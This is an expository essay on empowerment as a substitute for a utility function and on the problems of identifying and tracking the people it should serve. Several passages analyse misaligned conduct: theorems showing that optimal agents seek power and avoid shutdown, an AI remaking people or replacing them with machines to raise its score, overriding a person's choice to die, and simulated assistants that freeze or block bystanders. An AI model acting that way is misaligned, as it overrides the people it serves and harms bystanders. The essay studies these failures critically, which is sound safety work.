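# Agent identification and continuity of identity in empowerment measures

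## Empowerment and the argument that it can replace a utility function

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence the future. An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. The measure comes from research on artificial life, where *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general guide for adaptive systems. Some writers on AI safety have since proposed altruistic empowerment, an objective under which an AI maximises the empowerment of others, normally people, instead of its own. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the fullest case for it. The idea is attractive because such an AI would not have to learn what people value. However, it would have to identify the right people in its model of the world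 and keep track of them as they change. These two problems are called agent identification and continuity of identity.

Empowerment is meant to replace a utility function, a rule that scores possible futures so that a planner can compare them, with higher scores for better futures. For an AI that serves people, the intended utility function would rank futures by what those people care about, and nobody knows how to write that down. Klyubin and colleagues started with a more modest problem, that designers had to build and adjust a new utility function for every task. They looked for one that would suit any body in any environment, and noticed that money, high rank among chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves available to a player) are all worth having before one knows what to do with them. They summarized the idea colloquially as "everything else being equal,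 keep your options open."

### What the measure computes

To turn the slogan into a number they borrowed two ideas from the theory of communication. Mutual information says how much one thing reveals about another. Picture a sender who chooses a signal X and a receiver who gets Y, possibly garbled on the way. If the sender tosses a fair coin and the line transmits the result perfectly, Y carries 1 bit of information about X. If the line delivers "heads" whatever the sender does, Y carries none. In general, with p(x) as the probability that the sender picks x, p(y|x) as the probability that the receiver then gets y, and p(y) as the overall probability of y,

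I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of x and y. This quantity depends partly on the sender's habits, since someone who always picks the same signal conveys nothing even down a perfect line. Channel capacity removes the dependence. It is the largest mutual information that any choice of p(x) can achieve, and so it is a property of the line alone.

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's body and surroundings as a line of this kind. The agent is the sender, and its next n actions are the signal. What arrives at the other end is the state of the world n steps later, or, in the original version, the reading of the agent's own sensor at that moment. Write A for the sequence of actions starting at time t, and S for the state or reading at time t + n. Empowerment is the capacity of this action channel:

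E = max I(A;S), with the maximum over all probability distributions of A.

An agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same result has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable results has 1 bit. Empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent actually does or on whether any of the results is good.

In a deterministic world, where every sequence of actions has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can reach in n steps. For example, suppose a walker in a corridor can stay where she is, step left or step right. In the open corridor, her three actions lead to three different cells, so her one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If there is a wall immediately to her left, stepping left has the same result as staying, so she can reach only two cells and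 her empowerment is 1 bit. This is the maximum mutual information over all the probabilities she could assign to her actions, and she achieves it by moving right exactly half the time. If she chose among the three actions with equal probability, she would stay put two times in three, and the mutual information would be only 0.92 bits. Over n steps she can reach 2n + 1 cells from the open corridor and n + 1 cells from the wall, so the wall reduces her empowerment by 0.58 bits at a horizon of one step and by nearly 1 bit at a long one.

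The 2005 experiments apply the same counting in two dimensions. An agent on an unbounded grid that can stay or move to any of four neighbouring cells can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it starts. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. When the agent could not move the box, empowerment near it fell to as low as 5.86 bits because the box blocked some routes. When the agent could push the box and the sensor registered the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could move the box as well as itself. When the sensor did not register the pushable box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent's physical abilities were the same. Empowerment therefore depends on what the designer counts as a distinguishable outcome as well as on what the agent can do.

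That dependence is one reason later researchers often measure influence on the state of the world instead of on a sensor. Cannell points out that an agent that maximises control over its own input can score highly by using a mirror or, in a world made of text, a command that echoes whatever it types. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarises a talk in which David Abel used a single information measure to formalise both empowerment and plasticity, which is roughly an agent's openness to influence from outside. Abel also proved that no agent can maximise both at once.

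### The case for substitution

For Klyubin and his colleagues, empowerment was a rule of thumb for an agent with nothing more specific to go on. Cannell claims that, over a long enough future, an AI could pursue people's empowerment in place of nearly anything they might want. His target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He lists four statements and holds that at least one of them must be true:

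1. Instrumental convergence to empowerment fails in realistic environments.
2. Approximate empowerment is no use as a motivation for AGI.
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. An altruistic AGI differs from a selfish one only in maximising others' empowerment instead of its own.

He rejects the first three and concludes that the fourth is true. One commenter on the essay replied, correctly, that all four could logically be false. The list amounts to a claim that if convergence holds, approximations are useful and the AI has the necessary models, then the altruistic and selfish designs differ only in whose empowerment is calculated. That claim needs its own support, whether or not the first three items are true.

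Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals benefit from similar means, such as resources, safety and options. Someone who hopes to cure a disease and someone who hopes to build a palace can both use money, and both need to stay alive. Cannell credits Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with an early version of the claim for AI, and finds the same principle already in the work of Klyubin and colleagues. He considers it intuitively obvious and well supported. He adds that if it were false, that would also be good news, in a different way, presumably because a selfish AI would then have less reason to seize power.

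Cannell rejects the second statement partly as a consequence of convergence and partly on experimental evidence. Artificial agents that pursued only approximations of empowerment have moved to the centres of mazes, used keys, escaped predators, and learned to walk, jump and play games. He concedes that these worlds are simple and that in many of them the agent is given a correct model of how the world works. An AI in a realistic setting would have to learn its world model first, so he expects curiosity to come before control.

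As for the third statement, Cannell finds it hard to see how a highly intelligent system could work without models of itself and of others. To plan, it must predict its own future actions, and it can reuse much of the same machinery to predict other agents, as a chess player predicts an opponent's moves by asking what she would play herself. Both the selfish and the altruistic AI then predict possible futures, locate an agent in them, estimate that agent's empowerment and pick the plan with the highest estimate. They differ in the second step, where the selfish AI locates itself and the altruistic AI locates other people.

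Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, doubted in a comment on the essay that an AI would learn a usable concept of empowerment. He wrote that he has the concept himself but still has no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. Cannell replied that his proposal does not rely on a learned concept, because the designers would build the measure in as the AI's core objective. The AI would still have to find the person the measure applies to within a world model that it has learned for itself.

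Even if an AI can raise people's empowerment, it serves them well only if power is a good enough proxy for whatever they do value. Cannell bridges this gap with a claim about patience. Suppose that a person's values are a utility function that adds up the worth V(wₜ) of the world at each time t, with later times weighted by a discount factor β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.9, an outcome fifty steps away counts for about half a per cent of what it would count for now; at β = 0.999, it counts for 95 per cent. Let P(wₜ) be the person's power at time t, and let f be a planner that returns the best course of action for whatever total it receives. The claim is that, as β approaches 1,

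f( Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ) ≈ f( Σ βᵗ V(wₜ) ).

In words, for a wide class of values, the more the far future matters, the closer a plan that maximises power comes to one that maximises value. If this is right, an AI that plans far enough ahead can ignore V. Cannell sees a further advantage. Human values drift, so any error in a learned model of them grows with time, and an AI that properly accounted for this error would be very uncertain about what people will want in the distant future. He suggests that maximising power is equivalent to planning under that uncertainty.

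The limit is an informal sketch, and Cannell introduced a version of it in the comments with the words "If I had to formalize it quickly". He granted that the convergence holds only for some utility functions, but did not say which ones, in what sense two plans are approximately equal, or how close to 1 the discount factor must be for the approximation to be good. He also named a condition that everything else depends on, that P and V must refer to the same agents, and said that meeting it "seems like much of the challenge".

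### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the discussion Cannell also speaks of "convergence theorems". The best-known results of that kind are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues. The paper models the world as a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states, all visible to the agent, and in which each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. It represents a goal as a reward function that gives each state a number. The power of a state is, apart from a normalising factor, the average over many reward functions of how well a perfect planner could do from there. Empowerment measures information rather than achievable reward, but both quantities tend to rise as more futures become reachable.

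The theorems compare two actions. Suppose that relabelling the states can turn the set of futures available after the second action into part of the set available after the first. Then for most reward functions, the first action is optimal whenever the second is, and it also tends to leave the agent with at least as much power. Here "most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, the statement holds for at least half of the shuffled versions. When the discount factor is close to 1, the comparison depends on the situations in which the agent could remain indefinitely. Most goals then favour the action that keeps more of these available, which counts against any action that leads to shutdown.

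These theorems prove that perfect planners with most goals will tend to gather power on the way to those goals, but they do not prove Cannell's limit. Replacing a utility function with empowerment requires the converse, that a plan which gathers power for its own sake will also serve those goals well. A result that holds for a majority of shuffled reward functions also may not hold for the intended utility function. Moreover, the power in the theorems belongs to the optimising agent. If an AI does the optimising and a person receives the power, we must also assume that the person will be free to use it and will use it well.

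### Saving power and spending it

Most of Cannell's critics focused on that last step. In a comment on the essay, Charlie Steiner compared people's values to rivers that start in different places and power to the ocean they all flow into. An AI that cares only about people's power would lead them all to the same outcome, whatever their values had been. It would even have a reason to oppose the things people wanted power for, because doing them uses up power.

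Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, distinguishes T, what humanity wants for its own sake (he mentions truth, beauty, friendship, fun and kittens), from P, the power humanity would gather to get T. He objects that an AI that maximises P would help people gather power but would not help them "cash in" that power for T, and would have a reason to make sure they never want to. Cannell imagines that the AI first builds up people's power and that people later spend it. Byrnes likes this story but doubts it would happen, because the AI could foresee the spending while it was still in control and remake people to care about P directly.

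In replies that Byrnes printed alongside his own text, Cannell argued that power now is a proxy for value later, and that Byrnes was wrong to compare the two at the same moment. An AI built to maximise people's empowerment in 2048, for example, would be indifferent to how they used that empowerment in 2049. Byrnes agreed that an AI with such a fixed target would not have the problem he had described.

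A small example shows how much the date matters. A woman has thirty years to live and a sum of money that doubles every year she leaves it invested. She can spend the whole sum once, on something whose worth to her is proportional to the amount. If she is patient, her best plan is to save for twenty-nine years and spend in the thirtieth. An AI that maximises her wealth at the end of year twenty-nine serves her perfectly. An AI that maximises her wealth at the end of year thirty agrees with her first twenty-nine decisions but blocks the last, so she gets nothing she wanted. Two plans can therefore be nearly identical and differ in all of their value, which is why the loose "≈" in Cannell's limit matters so much.

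People use their power throughout their lives, not in a single year, and another commenter argued that any cut-off is hard to choose. A short one makes the AI short-sighted, and a long one has people hoarding for ever. The same commenter mentioned tourists who take a submarine trip and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, all of whom give up options on purpose. Cannell answered that much of what looks like giving up options is really exchange, as when someone turns money into friendships or a good story. He accepted that some of it is not, such as an expensive meal eaten alone. His remedy is to let empowerment cover the long term while the AI learns people's short-term values and discount factor from them. He thinks the short-term part is much easier to learn, and says this is why his title includes "almost". The concession is larger than that word suggests, because the AI now needs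 a model of human values after all, one good enough to determine when power should give way to the things it is for.

Byrnes also worried that a strong optimiser would seek out cases where empowering people no longer promotes what they value. Friendship, beauty and fun tend to make people more capable, so at present an AI that empowers people will usually promote them. But automatically enforced contracts might some day coordinate people better than trust does, and an AI could then make people more powerful by introducing such contracts and removing feelings like friendship and trust. Cannell thought this unlikely for three reasons: the learned short-term values would protect such feelings, the designers would control the discount schedule, and the AI would use a conservative model of the humanity it was to empower, which ruled out changing people very much. The first two reasons repeat his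 remedy for spending. The third restricts who counts as the same people afterwards, and empowerment does not supply that restriction by itself.

### Control that a person cannot use or does not want

Another comment contained a more direct objection to the formula. Suppose a person is forced to sit in front of a box that encrypts her every action and uses the output to determine the fate of the universe. Different actions lead to different universes, so her action channel has enormous capacity, but she has no idea which action leads where, so she cannot choose any future for its merits. The commenter added that people often prefer less power than they could have. They may want others to have a share, fear that power would corrupt them, or not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typing error.

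Cannell's essay had already raised a problem similar to the first half of this. Some string of characters of reasonable length, typed into a computer today, would give the person typing it control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A measure based on capacity alone would count that money as available to her, although she could never work out what to type. Cannell suggests counting only the states that an agent is likely to be able to reach, given a realistic model of its computing power. This would solve the problem of the encrypting box, but the measure would be more complicated than the one Klyubin and colleagues defined. It would not address the case of a person who understands her power perfectly well and wants less of it.

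The extreme case of such a person is someone who wants to die. In a comment on Cannell's essay, the LessWrong user JenniferRM asked what an empowering AI would do if a person decided to die after five hundred years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. Death would reduce her empowerment to zero. Cannell replied that an AI maximising only her empowerment would never want her to give up, though by then she might be too powerful for its wishes to matter. He added that an AI serving humanity as a whole might tolerate some suicides.

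Cannell also argued that preventing suicide is the right answer anyway, and that any successfully aligned AI would do it. In his main example, a cosmic ray gives a happy man named Bob a tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and even with it he would probably accept a cure if he had the choice. Cannell also expects people to become more patient as they get better at foreseeing the future, and so to care more about lasting power. Another participant objected that several countries permit euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral choice. Cannell's example is persuasive for someone like Bob, whose wish to die is a symptom of an injury, but it hardly applies to JenniferRM's mountaineer, who is neither ill nor in pain and has had five centuries to think the matter over.

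Cannell conceded elsewhere in the same discussion that the convergence does not hold for suicidal agents. His remedy for the expensive meal, which was to have a learned model handle short-term preferences separately, does not work here because the wish to die concerns every later moment. The two plans therefore grow further apart as the discount factor approaches 1.

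## Why both functions must refer to the same agents

Power can stand in for a person's utility function only if the power belongs to that person. Cannell thought much of the challenge was ensuring that the empowerment function "is identifying the same agents" as the desired utility function. He gave this one sentence in the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* and did not explain what it would involve.

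For the purpose of exposition, a simple notation makes the condition exact. Let w be a trajectory, meaning one complete course that the world might take, and let t be a moment in it. Let Tracked(w, t) be the systems whose empowerment the AI calculates at that moment, and let Intended(w, t) be the people whose interests the utility function is about. The requirement is

Tracked(w, t) = Intended(w, t), for every t and every trajectory w that the planner compares.

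The two rules have to agree even on trajectories that seem unlikely, because a planner looks for the trajectory with the highest score and tries to bring it about. Suppose they agree everywhere except in one future, where the AI replaces a woman with a far more powerful machine that the tracking rule still counts as her. That future gets the highest score because of the mistake, so the AI aims for it. Charlie Steiner raised this problem when Cannell suggested that an AI would have to preserve the identity of the people it empowered. He thought identity would be only a constraint on the search for power, so the AI would look for whatever future object had the most control and still counted as him by the AI's standard.

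An AI can choose good plans even if the two functions don't refer to exactly the same agents. If it tracks a woman's husband by mistake, and everything that gives him more options also gives her more, it will choose the same plans as if it had tracked her. But this requires their options to increase and decrease together in every future the AI considers, including those in which they divorce.

### One key and two people

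*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms. The agent with a key has more empowerment because she could reach more places. A variation on this example shows the problem with tracking the wrong agent.

Ann and Ben are in a building with one key, and an AI decides who gets it. Whoever holds the key can reach eight rooms and so has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. The other person can reach only two rooms and has 1 bit. Ann needs something that is equally likely to be in any of the eight rooms. The intended utility function counts only whether Ann gets what she needs.

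An AI that tracks Ann gives her the key, and she succeeds with probability 1. An AI that tracks Ben gives him the key, which leaves Ann with two of the eight rooms, so she succeeds with probability 1/4. In both cases the tracked agent has 3 bits of empowerment, the most that anyone in the building can have, so an engineer who monitored the AI by this number would see complete success either way. The engineer could discover the mistake by calculating Ann's empowerment, which would be only 1 bit, but would first have to know which person was Ann.

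Making the AI more capable does not help. Suppose a clumsy AI gets the key to the person it tracks only half the time and to the other person the rest of the time. Ann then succeeds with probability 5/8, whichever person the AI tracks. As the AI becomes more reliable, her chances rise towards 1 if it tracks her and fall towards 1/4 if it tracks Ben.

Yang and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in simulations. Each simulation placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, which the researchers calculated from how the simulated people actually behaved instead of taking the maximum over all possible behaviour. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its value when the assistant acted at random. In four sets of 100 layouts, which differed in what the assistant could do, the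 bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of cases.

These assistants tracked the person their designers meant them to track. But if an AI mistakes Ben for Ann, Ann is in the bystander's position. The results suggest that this mistake would often harm Ann, though not always, since in many layouts the bystander did no worse than with an assistant that acted at random. Even in those layouts, Ann could miss most of the help intended for her, because a random assistant isn't trying to help anyone.

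### Why convergence does not correct the mistake

The choice of agent matters even if instrumental convergence is true. Convergence is the claim that an agent would want power under nearly any goal it might have. Ann is better off with the key whether she is looking for a book or for medicine, so an AI can help her without knowing which she wants. But she is not necessarily better off when Ben has the key, because it helps him pursue his own goals, which may differ from hers.

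Convergence even explains why Ann and Ben are in conflict, since both have a use for the only key. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), summarises work by Capdepuy and others on agents that share an environment. In some cases, one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's. In others, each agent pursued its own empowerment and they all ended up with a lot of it. The outcome depends on the environment, so the AI can't assume that Ann will benefit from what it does for Ben.

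It matters who receives the power even if Ann's values are not about Ann. She may want a forest to survive long after her death and not care who protects it. The case for giving her power is still that she will use it to protect the forest. If the AI gives the power to Ben, who would like to build a golf course there, the forest is worse off than if neither of them had gained any.

A longer time horizon does not reduce Ann's loss either, although Cannell expected the difference between pursuing power and pursuing value to shrink as the discount factor β approaches 1. If Ann needs something from a new, randomly chosen room every day, the key lets her succeed every day, and her discounted total is 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β). Without the key she succeeds on average one day in four, so her expected total is a quarter as large. Tracking Ben therefore reduces her expected total by three quarters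 at every value of β. Her absolute loss, 0.75/(1 − β), grows from 7.5 successes at β = 0.9 to 750 at β = 0.999.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem that shows where the choice of agent enters a formal argument. The theorem goes from empowerment to reward, which is the direction Cannell needs. It assumes that the person's rewards are drawn uniformly from a wide range of possibilities, and it needs a technical condition on how the person and the robot move through the world. For a discount factor close to 1, the robot's empowerment objective is then a lower bound on a squared version of the person's objective. Roughly, a robot that gives a person enough empowerment also guarantees her some reward.

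Ann's situation resembles the first assumption, because she is equally likely to need any of the rooms. But in the theorem, the person who acts is also the person who receives the reward. Applied to Ben, the theorem would connect his empowerment with his own reward and imply nothing about Ann's.

### If Ann cares about Ben

The example has so far assumed that Ann is entirely selfish, but most people are not. Cannell accepted in the discussion that maximising the empowerment of a single human brain "could be a tragic failure" if it left no place for altruism. If Ann cares about Ben, giving him the key is not a complete loss to her.

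Suppose that Ben also needs something from one of the eight rooms, chosen at random. Ann's utility is 1 if she succeeds, plus λ if Ben does, where λ measures how much she cares about him. Her expected utility is 1 + λ/4 if she has the key and 1/4 + λ if Ben has it, a difference of ¾(1 − λ). If she cares half as much about Ben's success as about her own, the AI's mistake lowers her expected utility by 0.375 instead of 0.75. If she cares equally about both, the mistake doesn't change her expected utility, and if she cares more about Ben, as a parent might about a child, she would rather he had the key.

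Because Ann cares about Ben, the intended utility function also refers to him. The requirement is now harder to meet, since the AI has to identify both of them and know how much weight each should get. Suppose λ = 1 and the AI gives the key to Carl, a stranger to both. Ann's expected utility is then 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, when it would have been 5/4 if the AI had given the key to either her or Ben.

Ben may also care about Ann. If he opens any door she asks him to, she can reach all eight rooms through him, so her empowerment is 3 bits even though she has no key. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that much of an agent's ability to control the future comes through other agents. An AI that tracks Ann and has a good model of Ben would account for his helpfulness and could safely let him keep the key, whereas an AI that tracks Ben would give him the key whether or not he was helpful.

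An AI that is unsure whom to track might add up the empowerment of both candidates. In the building, the total is 3 + 1 = 4 bits whoever has the key, so the AI has no reason to prefer Ann. If it tosses a coin, she succeeds with probability 5/8, as she did with the clumsy AI.

Yang and colleagues tested an objective that gave the user and the bystander equal weight. This joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, and the researchers found no objective way to decide whom the assistant should put first. Tracking everyone who might be the intended agent therefore limits the damage from a mistake, but the intended agent gets less help than she otherwise would.

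### Four questions in one requirement

The example of the key assumes that Ann and Ben are two people, that each remains the same person from one day to the next, and that nobody else matters. An AI that had to find people in a learned world model could not assume any of this. It would need to determine which system is the agent now, which later system is still that agent, how many agents there are, and which of them it is meant to serve. Anyone who writes down an empowerment objective answers all four questions through the choice of variables, often without noticing.

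Choosing the action variable A decides which system is the agent now. Salge and colleagues divide the world into an agent's actuators, its sensors, its memory and the state of its environment, and note that empowerment requires a clear interface between agent and world. Empowerment can be calculated wherever someone draws that line, even if the placement isn't sensible. Cannell remarked that one could compute empowerment for an output channel that no agent controls and get the same result as if an agent did control it. The lever of an unattended drawbridge, for example, has 1 bit of empowerment if its position reliably determines whether the bridge is up or down.

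The same formula applies to any agent, and this is partly deliberate. Salge and colleagues list universality among the measure's advantages because it lets researchers compare very different agents on one scale. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which concerns robots that move among people, distinguishes "human empowerment" from "robot empowerment", but the two differ only in whose actions go into the formula.

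The time index raises the question of which later system is still the same agent in two places. First, when the horizon is n steps, A is a sequence of actions, and writing them as one sequence assumes that one agent will perform them all. Second, in a sum such as Σ βᵗ P(wₜ), the AI has to identify the same person at every later t before it can calculate her power. To do this, the AI must use some identity criterion, but it may be one that the person herself would reject. Cannell's essay therefore goes too far when it concludes from this that the AI will naturally preserve her identity.

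A bad identity criterion would not be apparent from the empowerment values. Salge and colleagues point out that one can still compute a comparable value for an agent that has completely changed its body. If the AI's forecast for Ann rises from 3 bits to 10, she may have acquired new abilities, or something else may have taken her place. One commenter on Cannell's essay feared that an empowering AI might leave people "half-preserved and horrifically mutilated". Cannell answered that unless people's own long-term values led there, such an outcome would be a failure to recognise their future selves, not a failure of empowerment. That distinction is fair, but it means the identity criterion alone must prevent the outcome.

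The number of agents depends on how many action channels the designer defines. Salge and colleagues note that one can always combine several actuators into a single variable, even when they are independent. The formula therefore treats one person's two hands the same way as two people with one hand each. Sometimes the grouping doesn't change the total empowerment. If two people each control their own light, they have 1 bit each, and if we treat them as a single agent, that agent has 2 bits.

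Total empowerment does change when people's actions interact. Suppose a vault opens only when two guards turn their keys together, and we distinguish only whether the door is open or shut. If we treat the guards as one agent, they have 1 bit of empowerment. If we treat them separately, each guard's empowerment depends on what the other does. Each has 1 bit, for a total of 2, if we assume the other will turn his key, and zero if we assume he won't.

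We could not tell from what the guards want whether to count one agent or two. Cannell imagines two agents with identical utility functions and world models. They would cooperate almost automatically but still have separate action channels, and therefore separate empowerment scores.

Finally, an objective that covers more than one person needs a set of people to sum over. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the AI such a set from the start. They measure a person's power by the goals she can attain, so that someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. The power of everyone in the set then goes into a total that gives most weight to those with the least. In its simplest version, with pᵢ as the power of person i in bits, the total is

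−log₂ Σ 2^(−pᵢ).

If Ann has the key and 3 bits of power, Ben has 1 bit, and both belong to the set, the total is −log₂(1/8 + 1/2), or about 0.68 bits. If only Ann belongs to it, the total is 3 bits, although nothing in the building has changed. A planner cannot take advantage of this while the set is fixed, but it could if the AI used its own rule to decide who belonged, since the total would rise whenever the rule excluded somebody with little power. Heitzig and Potham expect that identifying who counts as human will be difficult in very large settings, and they leave the problem open.

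Cannell would allow a much wider set. He asks whether an empowering AI would also serve animals, aliens, the dead and fictional beings, and answers "Maybe yes", depending on how broadly the AI recognises agency. He also writes that an AI that empowers only a fixed list of people may try to end reproduction, because raising children takes resources that those on the list could use. He expects this tendency to weaken as the set grows to include humanity in general.

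## How experiments choose whose empowerment to measure

Before researchers can train an assistant to empower someone, they have to decide which actions count as that person's. They have usually done this by naming one agent in a simulated world "the human", or by attaching the measure to a keyboard or a set of game controls. Several of the resulting assistants have been helpful, but in some cases the measure covered something other than the intended person. Those cases are more informative about agent identification than the successes.

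### A programmer represented by text

A large language model can suggest code while a programmer types, but long suggestions often begin well and then solve the wrong problem. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Empower, which trains models to stop sooner. A programmer has little influence on the program when she types routine code, because almost anyone would type the same thing. If an assistant types that code for her, she sooner reaches a choice that affects the program.

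The method cuts each finished program at a random point, gives a language model everything before the cut, and calculates the probability the model assigns to the text that follows. It then keeps the longest stretch of that text, starting at the cut, whose total probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the next four tokens have probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.32. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

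The link to empowerment is an inequality. Let X be the programmer's next token and Y the later text. Given the text so far,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) ≤ H(X),

where H(X), the entropy of X, measures how unpredictable the token is, and H(X|Y) measures how unpredictable it remains to someone who has seen the later text. If the next token is easy to predict, the programmer has little empowerment in typing it. The converse does not follow. An arbitrary variable name is hard to predict, so the method leaves it to the programmer as if it were an important decision.

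Ellis and colleagues also set the discount factor in their objective to zero, so only the influence of the next token counts. An assistant with this objective never has to work out whether tomorrow's user is the same person as today's.

The "human" in the formula is whoever continues the text, which during training was the language model Gemma-3-27B-it. The training data were its attempted solutions to 4,138 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, one per problem. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the method needs only human-written text, but the 2025 experiments used this model-written text. Gemma also stood in for the programmer in simulated tests on 554 contest problems. On average, Empower raised Gemma's success rate by 192% compared with an assistant trained on the same programs without the threshold.

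In the final experiment, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a small language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20-token suggestions. Participants preferred the Empower assistant 78% of the time (p = 0.015), which corresponds to 14 of the 18. The p-value matches the probability that at least 14 would prefer Empower if everyone had chosen by coin toss. A two-sided test would give about 0.031.

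Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted, 9.56 characters per suggestion instead of 12.91. But Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were roughly half as long, so the study can't show whether people liked being empowered or just liked being interrupted less. The simulations are more informative on this point, because Empower also did better there than assistants trained to make short suggestions.

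The study also used a much looser threshold than the main simulations, 1/16 instead of about 0.8, because participants in a pilot had tended to prefer that version. At this setting, the assistant can keep typing well beyond what the model can predict with confidence.

A lay summary accompanying the 2026 version describes training on text that the assistant "is confident every human would write". This explains how a model trained on Gemma's programs could help 18 strangers. It does what nearly any programmer would do next, so it does not need to identify the programmer it is helping. For the same reason, it cannot tell one person from another, or a person from a program. The formula would count two colleagues taking turns at the keyboard as one human, and would also count a script that typed code into the editor as a human.

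### The person whom the objective leaves out

A code editor has one keyboard, so there is only one person whose empowerment could be measured. The grid worlds of Yang and colleagues have two candidates, a user and a bystander. Both are simulated people who earn a reward by reaching a goal, and in some layouts they must touch a key first. In the main examples they have the same goal and can both stand on it at once, so neither gains if the other fails.

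To measure the user's empowerment, the program runs many simulations of what follows each move she could make now. It records where she ends up and calculates how much information her first move gives about her final position. It measures the bystander's empowerment the same way, using the other label.

The researchers define empowerment by people's actual behaviour, but the assistant does not know how people will behave. In practice, the calculation assumes that everyone moves at random, although the simulated people take the shortest route to their goals. It therefore measures the right person's empowerment but uses a poor model of her behaviour.

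In one layout, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant learns to push a box to one side, which frees the user but blocks the hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved out of the way. In another layout, the assistant can freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learns to do this more often as training goes on. Yang and colleagues found that the user's empowerment rose as the assistant froze the bystander more, perhaps because people on these grids cannot walk through each other and a frozen bystander gets in the way less.

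The bystander also lost empowerment when the assistant maximised any of three related measures: how widely the user's final positions varied, how many states she could reach, and how unpredictable her final state was. The problem is therefore not specific to one formula. When the researchers tried 110 placements of the key and the goal in the first layout, the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there.

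That 96% rate is much higher than the 27% to 56% in the four sets of generated layouts, and even those are not typical places. The program that generates them searches for a starting position with few exits and puts boxes next to the user. The percentages therefore measure how often this kind of harm occurs in cramped spaces, not how often it would occur in a home or a hospital.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. Some actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ each time. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than a reference assistant does, by a total of at least η, and that all its other differences from the reference give the bystander back at most ε. Then the bystander's loss is at least

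ηδ − ε.

For example, if the trained assistant blocks the hallway three more times, each blockage reduces the bystander's empowerment by half a bit, and the assistant's other actions restore at most 0.4 bits, she loses at least 1.1 bits. The proof only adds up gains and losses, but it shows that the bystander can lose empowerment even if the two people's goals don't conflict. It is enough that actions like blocking the hallway exist and that the assistant favours them.

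Yang and colleagues took for granted whose empowerment was measured and tested what happens to a person who is left out. Each simulated person keeps one body and one label for an episode of 50 steps, and nobody can divide or merge with anyone else. Outside a simulation, someone would have to assign the labels. The researchers mention a hospital robot whose user is a nurse and whose bystanders include the patients, though many patients might think they should be the users. Adding the bystanders to the objective, as in the joint version, would not avoid the problem because, as the researchers point out, the assistant would then have to know what actions each bystander can take.

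### Telling the helper from the person it helps

Even with only two agents, a measure can fail to separate the assistant's freedom from the person's. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) found and corrected a version of this problem in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. In their experiments, a "leader" pursues its own goal, and an "altruistic agent" that does not know the goal tries to give the leader more choice, defined as the variety of states the leader can reach. They used choice instead of empowerment because the altruistic agent can estimate it by watching, whereas calculating another agent's empowerment would require a list of that agent's possible actions and a simulator of the world.

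The state of the world includes the positions of both agents. Suppose the leader is equally likely to end up in either of two cells, and the altruistic agent in any of eight. The 16 combinations give a total variety of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but the leader accounts for only 1 bit. An altruistic agent that maximised this total could score well by moving at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore measured the variety that remains once the altruistic agent's own actions are known, which in this example is 1 bit. This correction works because the program already records which actions belong to which agent.

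In one of their grid worlds, a door separates the leader from an apple. Only the altruistic agent can operate the door's switch, and it must stay there to keep the door open. In another test, a game of tag, the leader needed protection from its pursuers. The researchers judged the altruistic agent by how much reward the leader obtained. Overall, it did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. In all the environments, the researchers decided in advance which agent was the leader.

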